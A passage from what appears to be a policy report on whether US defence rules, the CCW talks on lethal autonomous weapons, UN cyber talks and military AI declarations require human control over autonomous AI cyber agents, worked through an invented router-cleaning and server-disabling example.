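The rules on limits differ in the same way. Scharre reads the 2023 directive as preventing the Department from fielding autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography. A cyber commander can write an expiry date and a list of countries into an order, but no public rule requires the software to stop automatically when the date passes.

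There is a reasonable case against requiring the same senior review for cyber tools, because developers must keep changing them as the owners of target computers install updates that make old techniques useless. Allen warned in 2022 that if weapons with machine learning had to repeat the review after every retraining, an already formidable barrier might become insurmountable. He wrote that no part of the Department had yet tried to take a weapon through the review. The Department dealt with part of the problem in 2023 by requiring a new review only after substantial changes. Allen's point supports a lighter or faster approval process for cyber, but not dropping the requirements for an off switch or for limits on time and area, which developers can keep from one version to the next.

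### Legal reviews and reports to Congress

The Department's law of war programme applies to cyber operations too. Members of the Department must follow the law of war in every armed conflict, and lawyers must review weapons before the Department acquires them. The weakness is that this review depends on what counts as a weapon. Most services' rules would probably require a review of a tool for disabling servers, but might not require one for a tool that cleans routers, even though the agent using it enters hundreds of strangers' devices. Whether international law is adequate for such operations is a separate question.

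Lawyers who review a weapon usually ask whether the law prohibits it outright or whether it is indiscriminate by nature. To answer the second question for software that chooses its own targets, they need evidence of how it behaves. They can therefore scrutinize the design only as far as the test results allow.

Congress receives more information about cyber operations than the public does. Under laws passed since 2017, the defence secretary must give the defence committees:

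- written notice of a sensitive military cyber operation within 48 hours
- written notice within 48 hours when the military uses a cyber capability as a weapon
- the combined results, every quarter, of legal reviews of cyber capabilities intended as weapons

The notices about sensitive operations also cover defensive operations outside the Department's own networks. They apply only to operations with particular risks, for example if officials rate the likely collateral effects or the chance of political retaliation as medium or high. Disabling the server in the invented example could qualify, but the router clean-up might not, because its planners would expect few side effects.

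Congress receives all of these reports after the military has acted or the lawyers have finished their review, and none of these laws requires the Department to disclose whether a person or a program chose the target. A committee could learn that the military disabled a server in a third country but not that officers first heard of the server after it was down. The separate annual report on lethal autonomous weapons is unlikely to provide this information, since cyber tools are exempt from the approvals it covers and are rarely lethal.

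### AI principles and the end of the 2024 framework

The Department's five ethical principles for AI come closest to design rules that cover cyber. The Department adopted them in February 2020 for its AI in general and later built its Responsible AI programme around them. The programme covers the design, development, deployment and use of AI systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by GAO, Congress's watchdog. An AI agent that cleans routers should therefore have an off switch and be traceable, meaning that the relevant staff understand how it works.

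The principles have two drawbacks as a substitute for the directive. They cover only AI, so they don't apply to the ten-line script that strikes back at the apparent source of every attack, whereas the directive's test would cover such a script if it controlled a weapon. They are also much less specific. The principles call for testing within an AI system's defined uses, but they don't name officials who must approve the system before development or specify what happens if it can't stay within its limits.

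Their enforcement also looks weak. The Department leaves its components to carry out most of the Responsible AI programme, while the chief digital and AI officer provides guidance and oversight. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office that oversees the programme had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. The Department counted 378 uses of AI that month, and the ones GAO examined included agents.

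The meaning of "responsible" has also shifted. In a January 2026 strategy, the defence secretary described Responsible AI as using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. The ethical principles still apply, but this description is more about avoiding suppliers' restrictions than about people's ability to restrain a system.

Another set of rules applied for about a year and a half, starting in October 2024, when the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on AI and a framework for using AI in national security systems. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the framework prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. Because it covered national security systems generally,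 it could be used to impose common safeguards on the AI-enabled cyber tools that the directive left out.

President Trump ended this arrangement on 5 June 2026 with NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered an update of the directive. NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework, though the memorandum does not name it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with ideological mandates. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objected that NSPM-11 offers no comparable framework for protecting fundamental rights and little detail on how agencies should protect them.

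The White House ordered replacements. Officials had 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, which should follow the rules for civilian agencies as closely as is appropriate. The defence secretary and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI. These could restore some of the lost safeguards and might suit cyber agents better than the directive's rules for weapons. But the memorandum allows classified versions of the testing methods, so the public may not learn how they deal with an agent that acts on other people's computers.

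### The directive's duties and their cyber counterparts

In the table below, "absent" means no known rule imposes a similar duty on cyber capabilities. "Not public" means rules on the subject exist but the government keeps the relevant parts secret. The last row covers duties that Congress has attached to the directive by law.

| Duty for autonomous weapons | Closest counterpart for cyber capabilities | Status |
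|---|---|---|
| Design that allows appropriate levels of human judgment | The AI principles require staff to exercise appropriate judgment, but there is no similar design rule for all cyber tools | Partly covered |
| Testing | The July 2026 instruction on testing cyber capabilities | Covered |
| Limits on time and area, and a stop or a check with the operator if the system can't keep to them | Orders can set limits, but no public rule makes software enforce them | Partly covered |
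| A way for operators to switch the system off | The AI principles, for AI only | Partly covered |
| Legal review | The law of war programme and the services' own rules, for some tools | Partly covered |
| Compliance with the AI principles | The same principles | Covered |
| Senior approval before development and before fielding | None | Absent |
| New senior approval after a substantial change | None | Absent |
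| Conditions for supervised defence without senior review | NSPM-13 and military orders on when forces may respond | Not public |
| Reports to Congress on approvals and waivers | Notices of operations and results of legal reviews, with no duty to report on autonomy | Partly covered |

"Covered" means only that a rule exists, even if the rule is less strict than the directive or people don't follow it. A classified rule could fill some of the gaps, but nothing public indicates that one requires senior officials to approve the design of an autonomous cyber tool.

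The table lists only duties for autonomous weapons, so it omits the approval of individual uses, where the cyber rules are stricter. The directive does not require anyone to approve each use of a weapon that has passed review, while the cyber rules focus on approving individual operations. For a tool aimed at one known server, the cyber rules may give better protection than senior review would, but they lose much of that advantage if an approval covers whatever targets the software finds.

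### Human approval in 2026

Officials previewed a new Pentagon cyber strategy that emphasises offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry, according to *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). These priorities do not settle who must approve an action that an AI agent has chosen by itself.

Army Cyber Command's practice is more informative, although it concerns agents in the Army's own network. DefenseScoop reported in October that people check an agent's work and retrain the agent before moving on with it to the next task. They supervise the agent between tasks but don't necessarily approve each action within one. This suits work inside the network, where the Army can usually restore a machine that an agent has wrongly isolated. If an agent wiped someone else's router, a check afterwards would come too late for the owner.

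Lieutenant General Eubank said the command treats each agent like a human operator with basic skills and limits what it can do, DefenseScoop reported in October. The limits draw on people's experience operating, defending and attacking networks. The command plans to loosen them gradually, a process that resembles approving a design because commanders judge what an agent has shown it can do before they trust it with more. But the command sets the standard itself and can change it without the approval of the three senior officials who would have to review an autonomous missile.

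## How the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons leave cyber aside

The Geneva talks exclude cyber less explicitly than the US directive does. The GGE's December 2025 draft doesn't mention cyber operations, and neither does the central sentence of the definition the group agreed on in September 2026. Delegates have kept the subject out in other ways. They work under a treaty about weapons, their mandates refer to "lethal" systems, and they seldom bring up cyber except as a danger to the weapons they are discussing.

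### A treaty for particular kinds of weapon

The CCW is a 1980 framework convention to which members add protocols that each regulate one category of weapon. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) explains that there are five protocols so far, including one on blinding lasers and one on explosive remnants of war, and that a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. Autonomy fits this weapon-by-weapon structure badly, because it is a way of operating that many kinds of weapon can share. Cyber operations fit it even worse, since many of them involve nothing that people would recognise as a weapon.

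The convention doesn't define "conventional", and arms control specialists commonly use the word for any weapon that is not nuclear, chemical or biological. Software that counts as a weapon could be conventional in that sense. Vignard used the word more narrowly in her 2017 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, contrasting conventional systems with "intangible cyber operations".

The convention's link to armed conflict is a firmer limit. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 31 August session, records the British delegate giving this link as a reason for holding the talks under the convention. If the invented ministry's country is at peace, the convention doesn't apply when the agent disables the server, however lawyers classify the agent. Rules on design could still matter. The December draft asks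 states to review and test weapons before deploying them, so a state that built such an agent for use in war would have to start that work in peacetime.

The mandates narrow the subject further by limiting it to lethal systems. In 2013 the members authorised talks on "emerging technologies in the areas of lethal autonomous weapons systems", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They kept the word "lethal" when they created the GGE in 2016 and when they told it in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Few cyber operations kill anyone, so a delegate who wanted to discuss them would first have to explain why the mandate covers them.

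The consensus rule gives delegates another reason to keep the subject narrow. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that any of the 128 parties can block a decision, and that critics say this amounts to a veto and tends to produce weak outcomes or none. The parties adopted their latest protocol in 2003. A chair who needs every government's agreement has little to gain from a topic whose basic terms governments dispute.

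### Cyber as a danger to weapons

When the members set up the GGE, they asked for further consideration of the "risks posed by cyber operations in relation to LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems), according to Vignard. In a discussion paper for the first session, in 2017, the chair asked whether anyone could make autonomous machines foolproof against hacking, and whether delegates should picture autonomous systems as physical robots or as virtual machines. A serious discussion of virtual machines might have brought autonomous cyber operations into the talks.

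The question about hacking lasted longer. In 2019 the members adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under the one that concerns cyber, states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider safeguards, including cybersecurity against hacking and data spoofing (feeding a system false data).

Cyber came up again in this sense on 31 August 2026, the first day of the GGE's last session under its 2023 mandate. Turkey objected to a change in one of the proposed restrictions because some weapons need limited autonomy to finish a mission or defend themselves during a cyberattack. None of the first twelve delegations to comment on the draft that day, Turkey included, asked the group to include or exclude cyber operations.

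France came closest to covering software. Its delegate wanted a definition that was broad, technologically neutral and able to evolve, and said that a system's components need not all be in one physical place. Both remarks could support including software, but France did not draw that conclusion.

This silence is only weak evidence of what governments think. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had told delegates they had the room for only 30 more hours and asked them to keep to the text on the screen. A government that cared about cyber might have decided not to raise it that week. Still, governments that considered it essential would probably have said so before the group settled its definition.

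### UNIDIR's argument for looking at both

In 2017, as the GGE was starting work, Vignard argued for considering autonomous weapons and cyber operations together because software provides the autonomy in both. An agent that moves through a network can use much the same techniques as one that steers a robot, and the two differ mainly in where they act. Diplomats who concentrate on the physical weapon therefore risk giving too little attention to the software that makes the decisions.

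She also said that one set of officials followed the weapons talks and another followed the UN's talks on cyber security, with almost no overlap. Each group tended to discuss its technology as if it were developing in isolation, so neither had much reason to study how the two might affect each other.

Vignard described several such effects. The spread of autonomous weapons gives states a reason to develop cyber operations that can disable them, and the weapons' designers then have to respond. A weapon that loiters for a long time out of contact with its operators gives an enemy more time to find a flaw, and the same flaw may exist in every copy of the weapon. Operators may also miss tampering because they have grown used to the weapon's surprising behavior.

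Vignard was also concerned that automated systems could react to each other faster than people can intervene. She gave the example of two online booksellers whose pricing programs kept responding to each other until a textbook that normally cost less than $40 was listed for over $23 million. Both programs had followed their rules correctly. She thought military systems could escalate in a similar way, and that someone could use a cyber operation to trigger the escalation on purpose. The bookselling case shows how this can happen, but it is poor evidence of how likely it is between armed forces, which have much stronger reasons than booksellers to build in limits.

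Vignard then addressed the objection that cyberattacks are not lethal and so fall outside the CCW's subject. She cited Stuxnet, malware that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility by making them spin out of control. If code can wreck machinery, it could also kill people directly. She added that some definitions would not exclude cyber anyway. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, had proposed a definition that covered any weapon system that can select and attack targets without human intervention and did not require the weapon to be a physical object.

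Even so, she advised against merging the two sets of talks. Operations without a physical presence raise hard questions about what "territory" and "armed attack" mean in the UN Charter, which she thought physical weapons do not. A drone that crosses a border has clearly entered another state's territory. When the agent in the invented example deletes a few files from routers in 12 countries, it is less clear how this affects their sovereignty.

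She concluded that delegates should stay aware of cyber even if they decided to exclude it. She warned that what they said about human control could have "normative or even legal ramifications" for autonomous cyber operations. A government that accepts a standard of control for missiles may later have to explain why a lower standard is enough for software that selects its own targets.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

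The group calls its definition a "working characterization" to show that it is not a settled legal definition. The December 2025 version is in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's evolving draft. Aurel Sari quotes and analyses the version of 4 September 2026 in the EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

| Element | December 2025 | September 2026 |
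|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" |
| What it can do | "identify, select, and engage a target" | "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Lethality | Only in the name "lethal autonomous weapon system" | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
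| Human role | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |

Both versions require at least one weapon, but neither defines "weapon". That wording suits a drone, whose missile is the weapon and whose camera and processor are the components. In the invented example, a lawyer could treat the code that shuts down the server as the weapon, and the parts of the agent that detect the attack and find the server as the components. This reading works only if code can be a weapon, which is unsettled in Geneva, as it is in Washington. The router clean-up would probably not meet the weapon requirement, and blocking traffic certainly would not.

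The chair added "functionally" to "integrated" in December 2025. In August, the United States objected to "functionally integrated". It wanted to make clear that the system as a whole, not each component, identifies and engages targets. The group replaced the phrase with "operating together", which the chair said meant the same thing.

Sari doubts this. He reads the old wording as covering only components that a weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording could cover a much looser network of sensors, analytical software and weapons, whose parts may change from one attack to the next.

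The agent itself fits either wording, because its parts were built to work together. The change matters more for software that never attacks anything. Suppose an agent breaks into a phone network, locates an enemy officer's handset and sends the position to a drone, which fires without anyone's approval. Under the September wording, the break-in software could count as a component of a lethal autonomous weapon system, even though it is hardly a weapon by itself. Sari points out that states might then have to give such components a legal review, and that it is unclear whether the group intended this. Some cyber tools may therefore fall under the definition as parts of a physical weapon, regardless of what delegates decide about standalone cyber operations.

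The chair restored "identify" in December because several delegations saw identification and selection as separate phases of targeting, according to the United Nations' transcript of 2 March 2026. A system must identify, select and engage a target. The agent does all three if it traces the attack to the server and disables the server without help. If officers load the server's address beforehand, they have selected the target.

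The September text also excludes a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine its specific target or "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations' transcript of 4 September 2026, the chair stated for the record that a specific group means a particular formation the personnel have identified, not a class of targets within which the system makes its own choice. This is close to the Pentagon's distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank, and it leads to the same result for the routers. An approved list of 400 addresses would take the agent out of the definition, but a standing order to clean any router with certain malware would not.

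Neither version limits targets to people or vehicles, and the December draft mentions damaging or destroying objects. A server is an object, so it can be a target in the ordinary sense. It is less certain that shutting it down for an hour counts as engaging it, because neither version defines "engage". It is even harder to say that the agent engages a router by cleaning it.

The phrase "loss of life" does the most to keep cyber operations out. In the December text, lethality appeared only in the system's name, and a sub-paragraph said that using a system only to injure people or damage objects would not exclude it. The United States wanted the main sentence to refer to lethal force. France opposed a definition of lethality because international humanitarian law contains none. The September text puts loss of life into the main sentence, but the chair recorded that the words "is capable of"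 apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. He added that a system's purpose or primary function is irrelevant, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals framed in those terms.

The definition classifies systems by what they are able to do. It therefore covers a drone designed to destroy radars, because the drone's warhead can kill the radar's crew. Nobody dies when a rented server shuts down, but that one attack isn't enough to exclude the agent from the definition.

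The agent meets the condition of **no human intervention** when it acts alone. It probably also meets it when an officer watches and could stop it but doesn't, because an officer who only watches has not intervened.

### A server that also runs a hospital

Suppose the attacker has rented space on a machine that also runs a hospital's medication records. The agent shuts the machine down, nurses lose access to the records, and a patient dies after receiving the wrong dose.

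The agent's code is the same as in the original example, so if it can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life here, it could already do so when the server hosted only the attacker's tools. Read literally, this part of the definition covers any agent that can disable whatever servers it enters, from the day it is built, because such an agent is capable of killing.

A lawyer could argue against that conclusion by saying that the weapon's own effect must cause the death, as an explosion does. In the hospital case, the death also depends on a missing record and a nurse's mistake. The September sentence does not distinguish direct from indirect effects, so it allows both readings. The narrower one seems more sensible, because the literal one would count almost any autonomous software that can switch off other people's machines as a lethal weapon. But the chair's insistence on capability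 favours the literal reading, even if he was probably thinking of drones and missiles.

The narrower reading would not exclude all cyber operations. If an agent opened the gates of a dam or made a chemical plant explode, people would die from the physical effect of the attack. Such an agent would meet every part of the September definition, provided that malicious code can be a weapon and that the agent itself chose the target.

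The wording used in the Geneva talks excludes most cyber operations only because they don't kill. It doesn't exclude those that do, but delegates haven't discussed them. The US directive, by contrast, exempts even software that could flood a town.

### What the group agreed in September

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after dropping or softening several provisions. Løvold reports that US and Russian representatives had pushed to delete or weaken widely supported provisions, which one person familiar with the talks called "death by a thousand paper cuts". One paragraph in the December draft said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations' transcript of 3 September 2026, the chair removed a paragraph because some delegations rejected its "shall" as treaty language and he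 feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Austria noted that the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing.

Governments also disagreed about how much the result committed them to. Turkey said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, and it opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch found in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the group's progress but gave negotiators enough to start with. In the same week, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states that supported the group's work as a basis for negotiations, compared with the 42 behind a similar joint statement a year earlier.

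### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was to decide the next step. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of them that year. On 23 October Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the responsible committee, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028.

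States can veto decisions in the CCW but not in the UN General Assembly, where negotiations had wide support. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the CCW to start negotiating an instrument, Løvold reports. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine countries abstained.

The opponents had more influence in Geneva. The United States favoured voluntary norms, according to JURIST, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies. On 21 November, a day later than planned, the conference mandated the GGE to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. The group must then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer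 robots agree to more talks* (2026) said opposition from big arms producers had watered down the agreement.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, which had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, criticised the decision as diluted.

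The main dispute was about legal force and did not involve cyber. The new mandate keeps the word "lethal" but leaves open what counts as a weapon. In the December draft, the group reserved the right to modify its characterisation and to exclude "certain types of systems" later. Italy had asked in August to postpone exclusions of this kind to the next phase. The September text also leaves room for future understandings, as Turkey pointed out. Between now and 2028, negotiators could therefore add an exemption like the one in the US directive, or state that software counts as a weapon when it can kill.

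The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single government could block either the inclusion of cyber operations or an explicit exemption for them. The final instrument is therefore more likely to omit the subject than to do either. If it does, each state's lawyers will have to decide whether it covers an agent that could open a dam's gates, and they may not all reach the same answer.

A government that wanted rules specifically for autonomous cyber operations could also propose a separate protocol. One of the Review Conference's main committees has the established task of considering proposals for additional protocols, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). But review conferences are usually held only every five years, and a new protocol would face the same consensus rule.

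### Whether cyber belongs in these talks

The best reason to leave cyber out is that the talks are hard enough without it. In the last week of a three-year mandate, delegates were still arguing over the words "functionally integrated" and the place of lethality. Adding cyber would bring in disputes about sovereignty, espionage and what counts as an armed attack, and governments would want to protect their secret units. Scharre recalled that the US directive left cyber out for much the same pragmatic reason, as people familiar with the drafting had already told Vignard.

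But a pragmatic reason justifies only a delay in addressing cyber operations. The members have adopted no protocol since 2003, so waiting until they finish with physical weapons could postpone cyber indefinitely. The narrower agenda has also failed to persuade the United States or Russia to accept binding rules. A wider agenda probably wouldn't have persuaded them either, and it would have given them more to object to.

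The second reason is that rules would be hard to verify. Vignard thought it might be nearly impossible to tell whether a piece of code was military, and she doubted that states or companies would let inspectors read it. Anyone can copy software and send it across the world in seconds. A list of forbidden tools would be out of date before governments agreed on it, and some attacks rely on flaws that only the attacker knows about beforehand. She also cited the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls. Its attempt to limit the spread of intrusion software hampered legitimate security research.

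Many of these problems also apply to the weapons already under discussion. A drone that needs a pilot's approval to fire and one that doesn't may be physically identical, so an inspector would have to examine the software there too. Vignard listed verification as a difficulty for both fields. Instead of inspections, the December draft relies on duties that each state would carry out itself, such as reviewing weapons for legality, testing them realistically, training operators and investigating incidents. The ministry could do all of this for its agent without showing the code to another government. Other states would have little way of knowing whether it had, as is also true of its missiles.

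Governments can also point out that the UN has a separate process for cyber, which goes back to a Russian resolution of 1998. But when Vignard compared the two processes in 2017, the UN cyber expert groups had affirmed that international law applies in cyberspace and recommended norms for states' behaviour, but had not taken up meaningful human control or the legal review of new weapons.

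## How UN cyber talks and military AI declarations treat autonomous cyber operations

Governments that want to keep cyber out of the Geneva talks can point out that cyber has its own UN forum, which became permanent in 2026. But in more than twenty years of UN cyber talks, states have not agreed that a person must decide before a government's software acts on someone else's computer. Separate declarations and resolutions on military AI come closer, because states worded several of them broadly enough to include software that works only inside networks. But their duties on the human role are general, and none is specific to cyber operations.

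### The 11 norms and a state's intentions

The UN cyber talks have continued under several names. *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), from EU Cyber Direct, counts six rounds of UN cyber expert groups since 2004 and two rounds of an Open-ended Working Group that every UN member could join. UN documents call the subject "information and communications technologies", or ICTs.

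In 2015 one of the expert groups recommended 11 voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour, and UN members later agreed to be guided by them. The UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), which contains the Working Group's final report, restates several of them. Under these norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts, and they should respond to appropriate requests to mitigate attacks from their territory on another state's critical infrastructure.

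In the invented example, these norms give the ministry a way to deal with the 400 hijacked routers without breaking into them. If its networks count as critical infrastructure, it can ask the 12 governments to act. It can find the right officials through a global directory of contact points, available since May 2024, which the UN Secretariat tests every six months. But asking 12 governments could take hours or days, while an agent might clean the routers in minutes. The norms don't settle what the ministry may do while it waits.

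Another norm is that states should not, contrary to their obligations under international law, intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public. The word "intentionally" is hard to apply when software chooses the target. If the attacker's server also ran a hospital's records and nobody at the ministry knew, it would be hard to show that the ministry intended to harm the hospital. Officials who release an agent without making it check what else a server does have arguably accepted that risk, but accepting a risk is not clearly the same as intending the damage. The norm may therefore restrain officials less as they leave more choices to software.

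Under the norm closest to a rule on human decisions, a state responding to an incident should consider all relevant information, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution, and the nature and extent of the consequences. An agent that sees only network traffic can't do this well, since the context may include a diplomatic crisis or a warning from an ally. But the norm is addressed to states, and the experts did not specify that an official must consider these things before each response. A government could claim that its officials considered them when they approved the agent.

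### AI in the Working Group's final report

The second Working Group met from 2021 to 2025. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) lists the accelerated adoption of AI, particularly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, among the developments surrounding the group's work. Yet the final report, which the group adopted by consensus in July 2025, contains little more than one paragraph on AI.

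In that paragraph, states said that technologies are neutral in themselves and that AI could create both vulnerabilities and security solutions. They noted that AI models had "reduced barriers to entry for the undertaking of malicious ICT activities", and gave AI-generated malware and deepfakes as examples. They also wanted AI systems and their training data to be safe and secure. The report does not cover a government's own software selecting targets, or a human decision before that software acts outside the government's networks.

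States did worry about "unintentional escalation", but they linked it to the spread of commercial hacking tools, not to automation.

The report's legal section is more useful for the invented example. States reaffirmed that sovereignty and the ban on intervening in other states' affairs apply to governments' use of ICTs. They also agreed that a cyber operation can break these rules without amounting to a use of force. A government can't avoid the rules by leaving the work to an agent. The rules limit what the ministry may do to the routers, but not how it divides the decisions between officers and software.

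### The permanent mechanism's first year

The Working Group's successor, usually called the Global Mechanism, spent much of 2026 on procedure. Delegates failed to adopt an agenda at their organisational session in March and adopted one only on 20 July, when their first substantive meeting opened in New York, according to an automatic transcript, the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). They take all decisions by consensus, as the Geneva delegates do.

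AI was a major topic that week, according to Access Now's *Oral statement at the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. The UN transcript of the debate on threats shows the Dutch delegate warning that the growing use of agentic AI was accelerating cyber threats, and saying that defenders should use the same tools to improve "detection, analysis, and response". The delegate did not say whether "response" included actions on other people's computers.

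New Zealand wanted the mechanism to avoid repeating the work of other UN bodies on AI and to focus on "building shared understanding of the implications of AI for cybersecurity". Access Now, a digital rights group, also called on delegates not to duplicate other processes. This division of work is reasonable, but it could leave the human role in military cyber operations to people discussing drones and targeting software.

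Russia's delegation had different priorities and called for legally binding agreements on information security, according to NAIIS's *Substantive Work of the UN Global Mechanism Has Commenced* (2026). NAIIS, a Russian association that took part in an online meeting beforehand, wanted new obligations to help protect supply chains and stop the spread of malicious software. Its account mentions neither AI nor autonomy. Russia wants binding rules for cyber while resisting them for autonomous weapons, but the rules NAIIS describes would not address who decides to act.

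In a speech on 22 July, published as *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), ICRC legal adviser Noa Schreuer asked states to consider whether international law protects people well enough from "increasingly autonomous ICT capabilities", or whether states should add further limits.

The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), a working paper for the mechanism's members, gives the reasons. Some AI tools can now carry out complex tasks at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to the final effect. States and civilian hackers are building AI into their cyber operations. The ICRC fears that greater speed, scale and autonomy will make indiscriminate attacks, incidental harm to civilians and uncontrolled escalation more likely, especially where networks are closely connected.

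The ICRC asked states this as a question and did not propose that a person approve each operation. Its question was also about armed conflict. If states responded by adding limits only for wartime, those limits would not apply to a ministry that cleaned routers in peacetime.

The mechanism's two thematic groups were due to hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December 2026. One will deal with specific security challenges and the other with helping countries build their cyber defences. According to the UN transcript of the closing session, states will consider the results at the 2027 plenary, but the chair was still discussing the terms with them in July. As of early December, states had not agreed on any text about autonomous cyber operations under the mechanism.

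### The Political Declaration and senior oversight

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. By 1 November that year, 32 states had endorsed it (Lieber Institute, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, 2023). By March 2024, 54 had (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). The declaration is not legally binding.

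The declaration's definition of AI covers software that works entirely in the digital realm as well as software that steers a physical machine. The declaration therefore applies to an AI agent that a defence ministry uses to remove malware from routers or disable a server, although it does not single out cyber operations. It probably does not cover a ten-line script that strikes back at the apparent source of every attack, because its measures concern military AI. The script would still count as autonomous under the declaration, since it needs no human action once switched on.

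Endorsing states agreed that military AI must be accountable, including through use "within a responsible human chain of command and control", in the words of the February 2023 version that beSpacific reproduced in *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Under the November version, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications, whether or not it is a weapon. States should also test their systems rigorously, build in safeguards, define clear functions and train staff, according to the summary in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*.

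The measure on senior officials is striking because the same government had reissued its directive, with the cyber exemption, in January 2023. The two policies are compatible because the declaration prescribes no procedure and each state decides which applications are high-consequence. The Pentagon could classify an agent that disables foreign servers as high-consequence, but not one that only deletes malware.

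The declaration does not require anyone to approve individual operations. Under a standing order to clean any router infected with certain malware, an agent that picks the routers itself is arguably still working within a human chain of command.

### REAIM's guidance on human judgement

The Hague meeting was also the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that brings together governments, companies and researchers. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, states endorsed a blueprint that called for appropriate human involvement in military AI, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force.

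The third summit, held in A Coruña in 2026, produced the text *Pathways to Action*. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, lists 45 endorsing states. The United States, China, Russia and Israel are not among them.

*Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) covers AI in the military domain generally and makes no exception for cyber. But the only cyber threats it mentions are those to AI systems themselves, which is also how cyber usually comes up in the Geneva talks.

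Its most direct statement on human decisions is about AI that advises decision-makers. The endorsing states agreed that such tools should help people exercise their judgement rather than replace it. This fits an agent that sends an officer a list of 400 addresses and a recommendation. It fits less well if the agent cleans the routers by itself, because the agent is then making the decision. One could read the statement as a reason not to let the agent go that far, but it addresses decision support and does not rule out other kinds of system.

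Under the next sentence, which is broader, the nature and degree of human involvement should be appropriate to the operational context, the system's function and technical characteristics, the training and fatigue of the people involved, and the risks and benefits. This guidance is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much human involvement an operation needs. Officials can use it to argue for human approval for each router, because the operation might crash strangers' equipment, or for no approval at all, because the attack is fast and the night shift is tired.

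The endorsing states also recommended legal reviews of "weapons, means, and methods of warfare enabled by AI". A malware-removal tool that isn't a weapon might still be a means or method of warfare, so this wording could cover software that a review of weapons alone would miss, but only if the software is intended for war. Other recommendations include audit trails and clear chains of command, which would help investigators find out afterwards why the agent disabled a particular server.

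### The General Assembly's talks on military AI

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on AI in the military domain, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Because the Assembly set aside only those weapons, the subject includes AI in cyber operations unless states decide otherwise. The resulting report, the UN's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, collects governments' views and proposals and sets out next steps. The ICRC's 2026 working paper cites the organisation's own submission for that report when it describes the dangers of AI in cyber operations, so the ICRC has raised the subject in both sets of talks.

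A year later, 167 states voted for a second resolution, which set up an informal exchange of views in Geneva, according to the UN record of the vote. Five voted against (Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and five abstained. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution.

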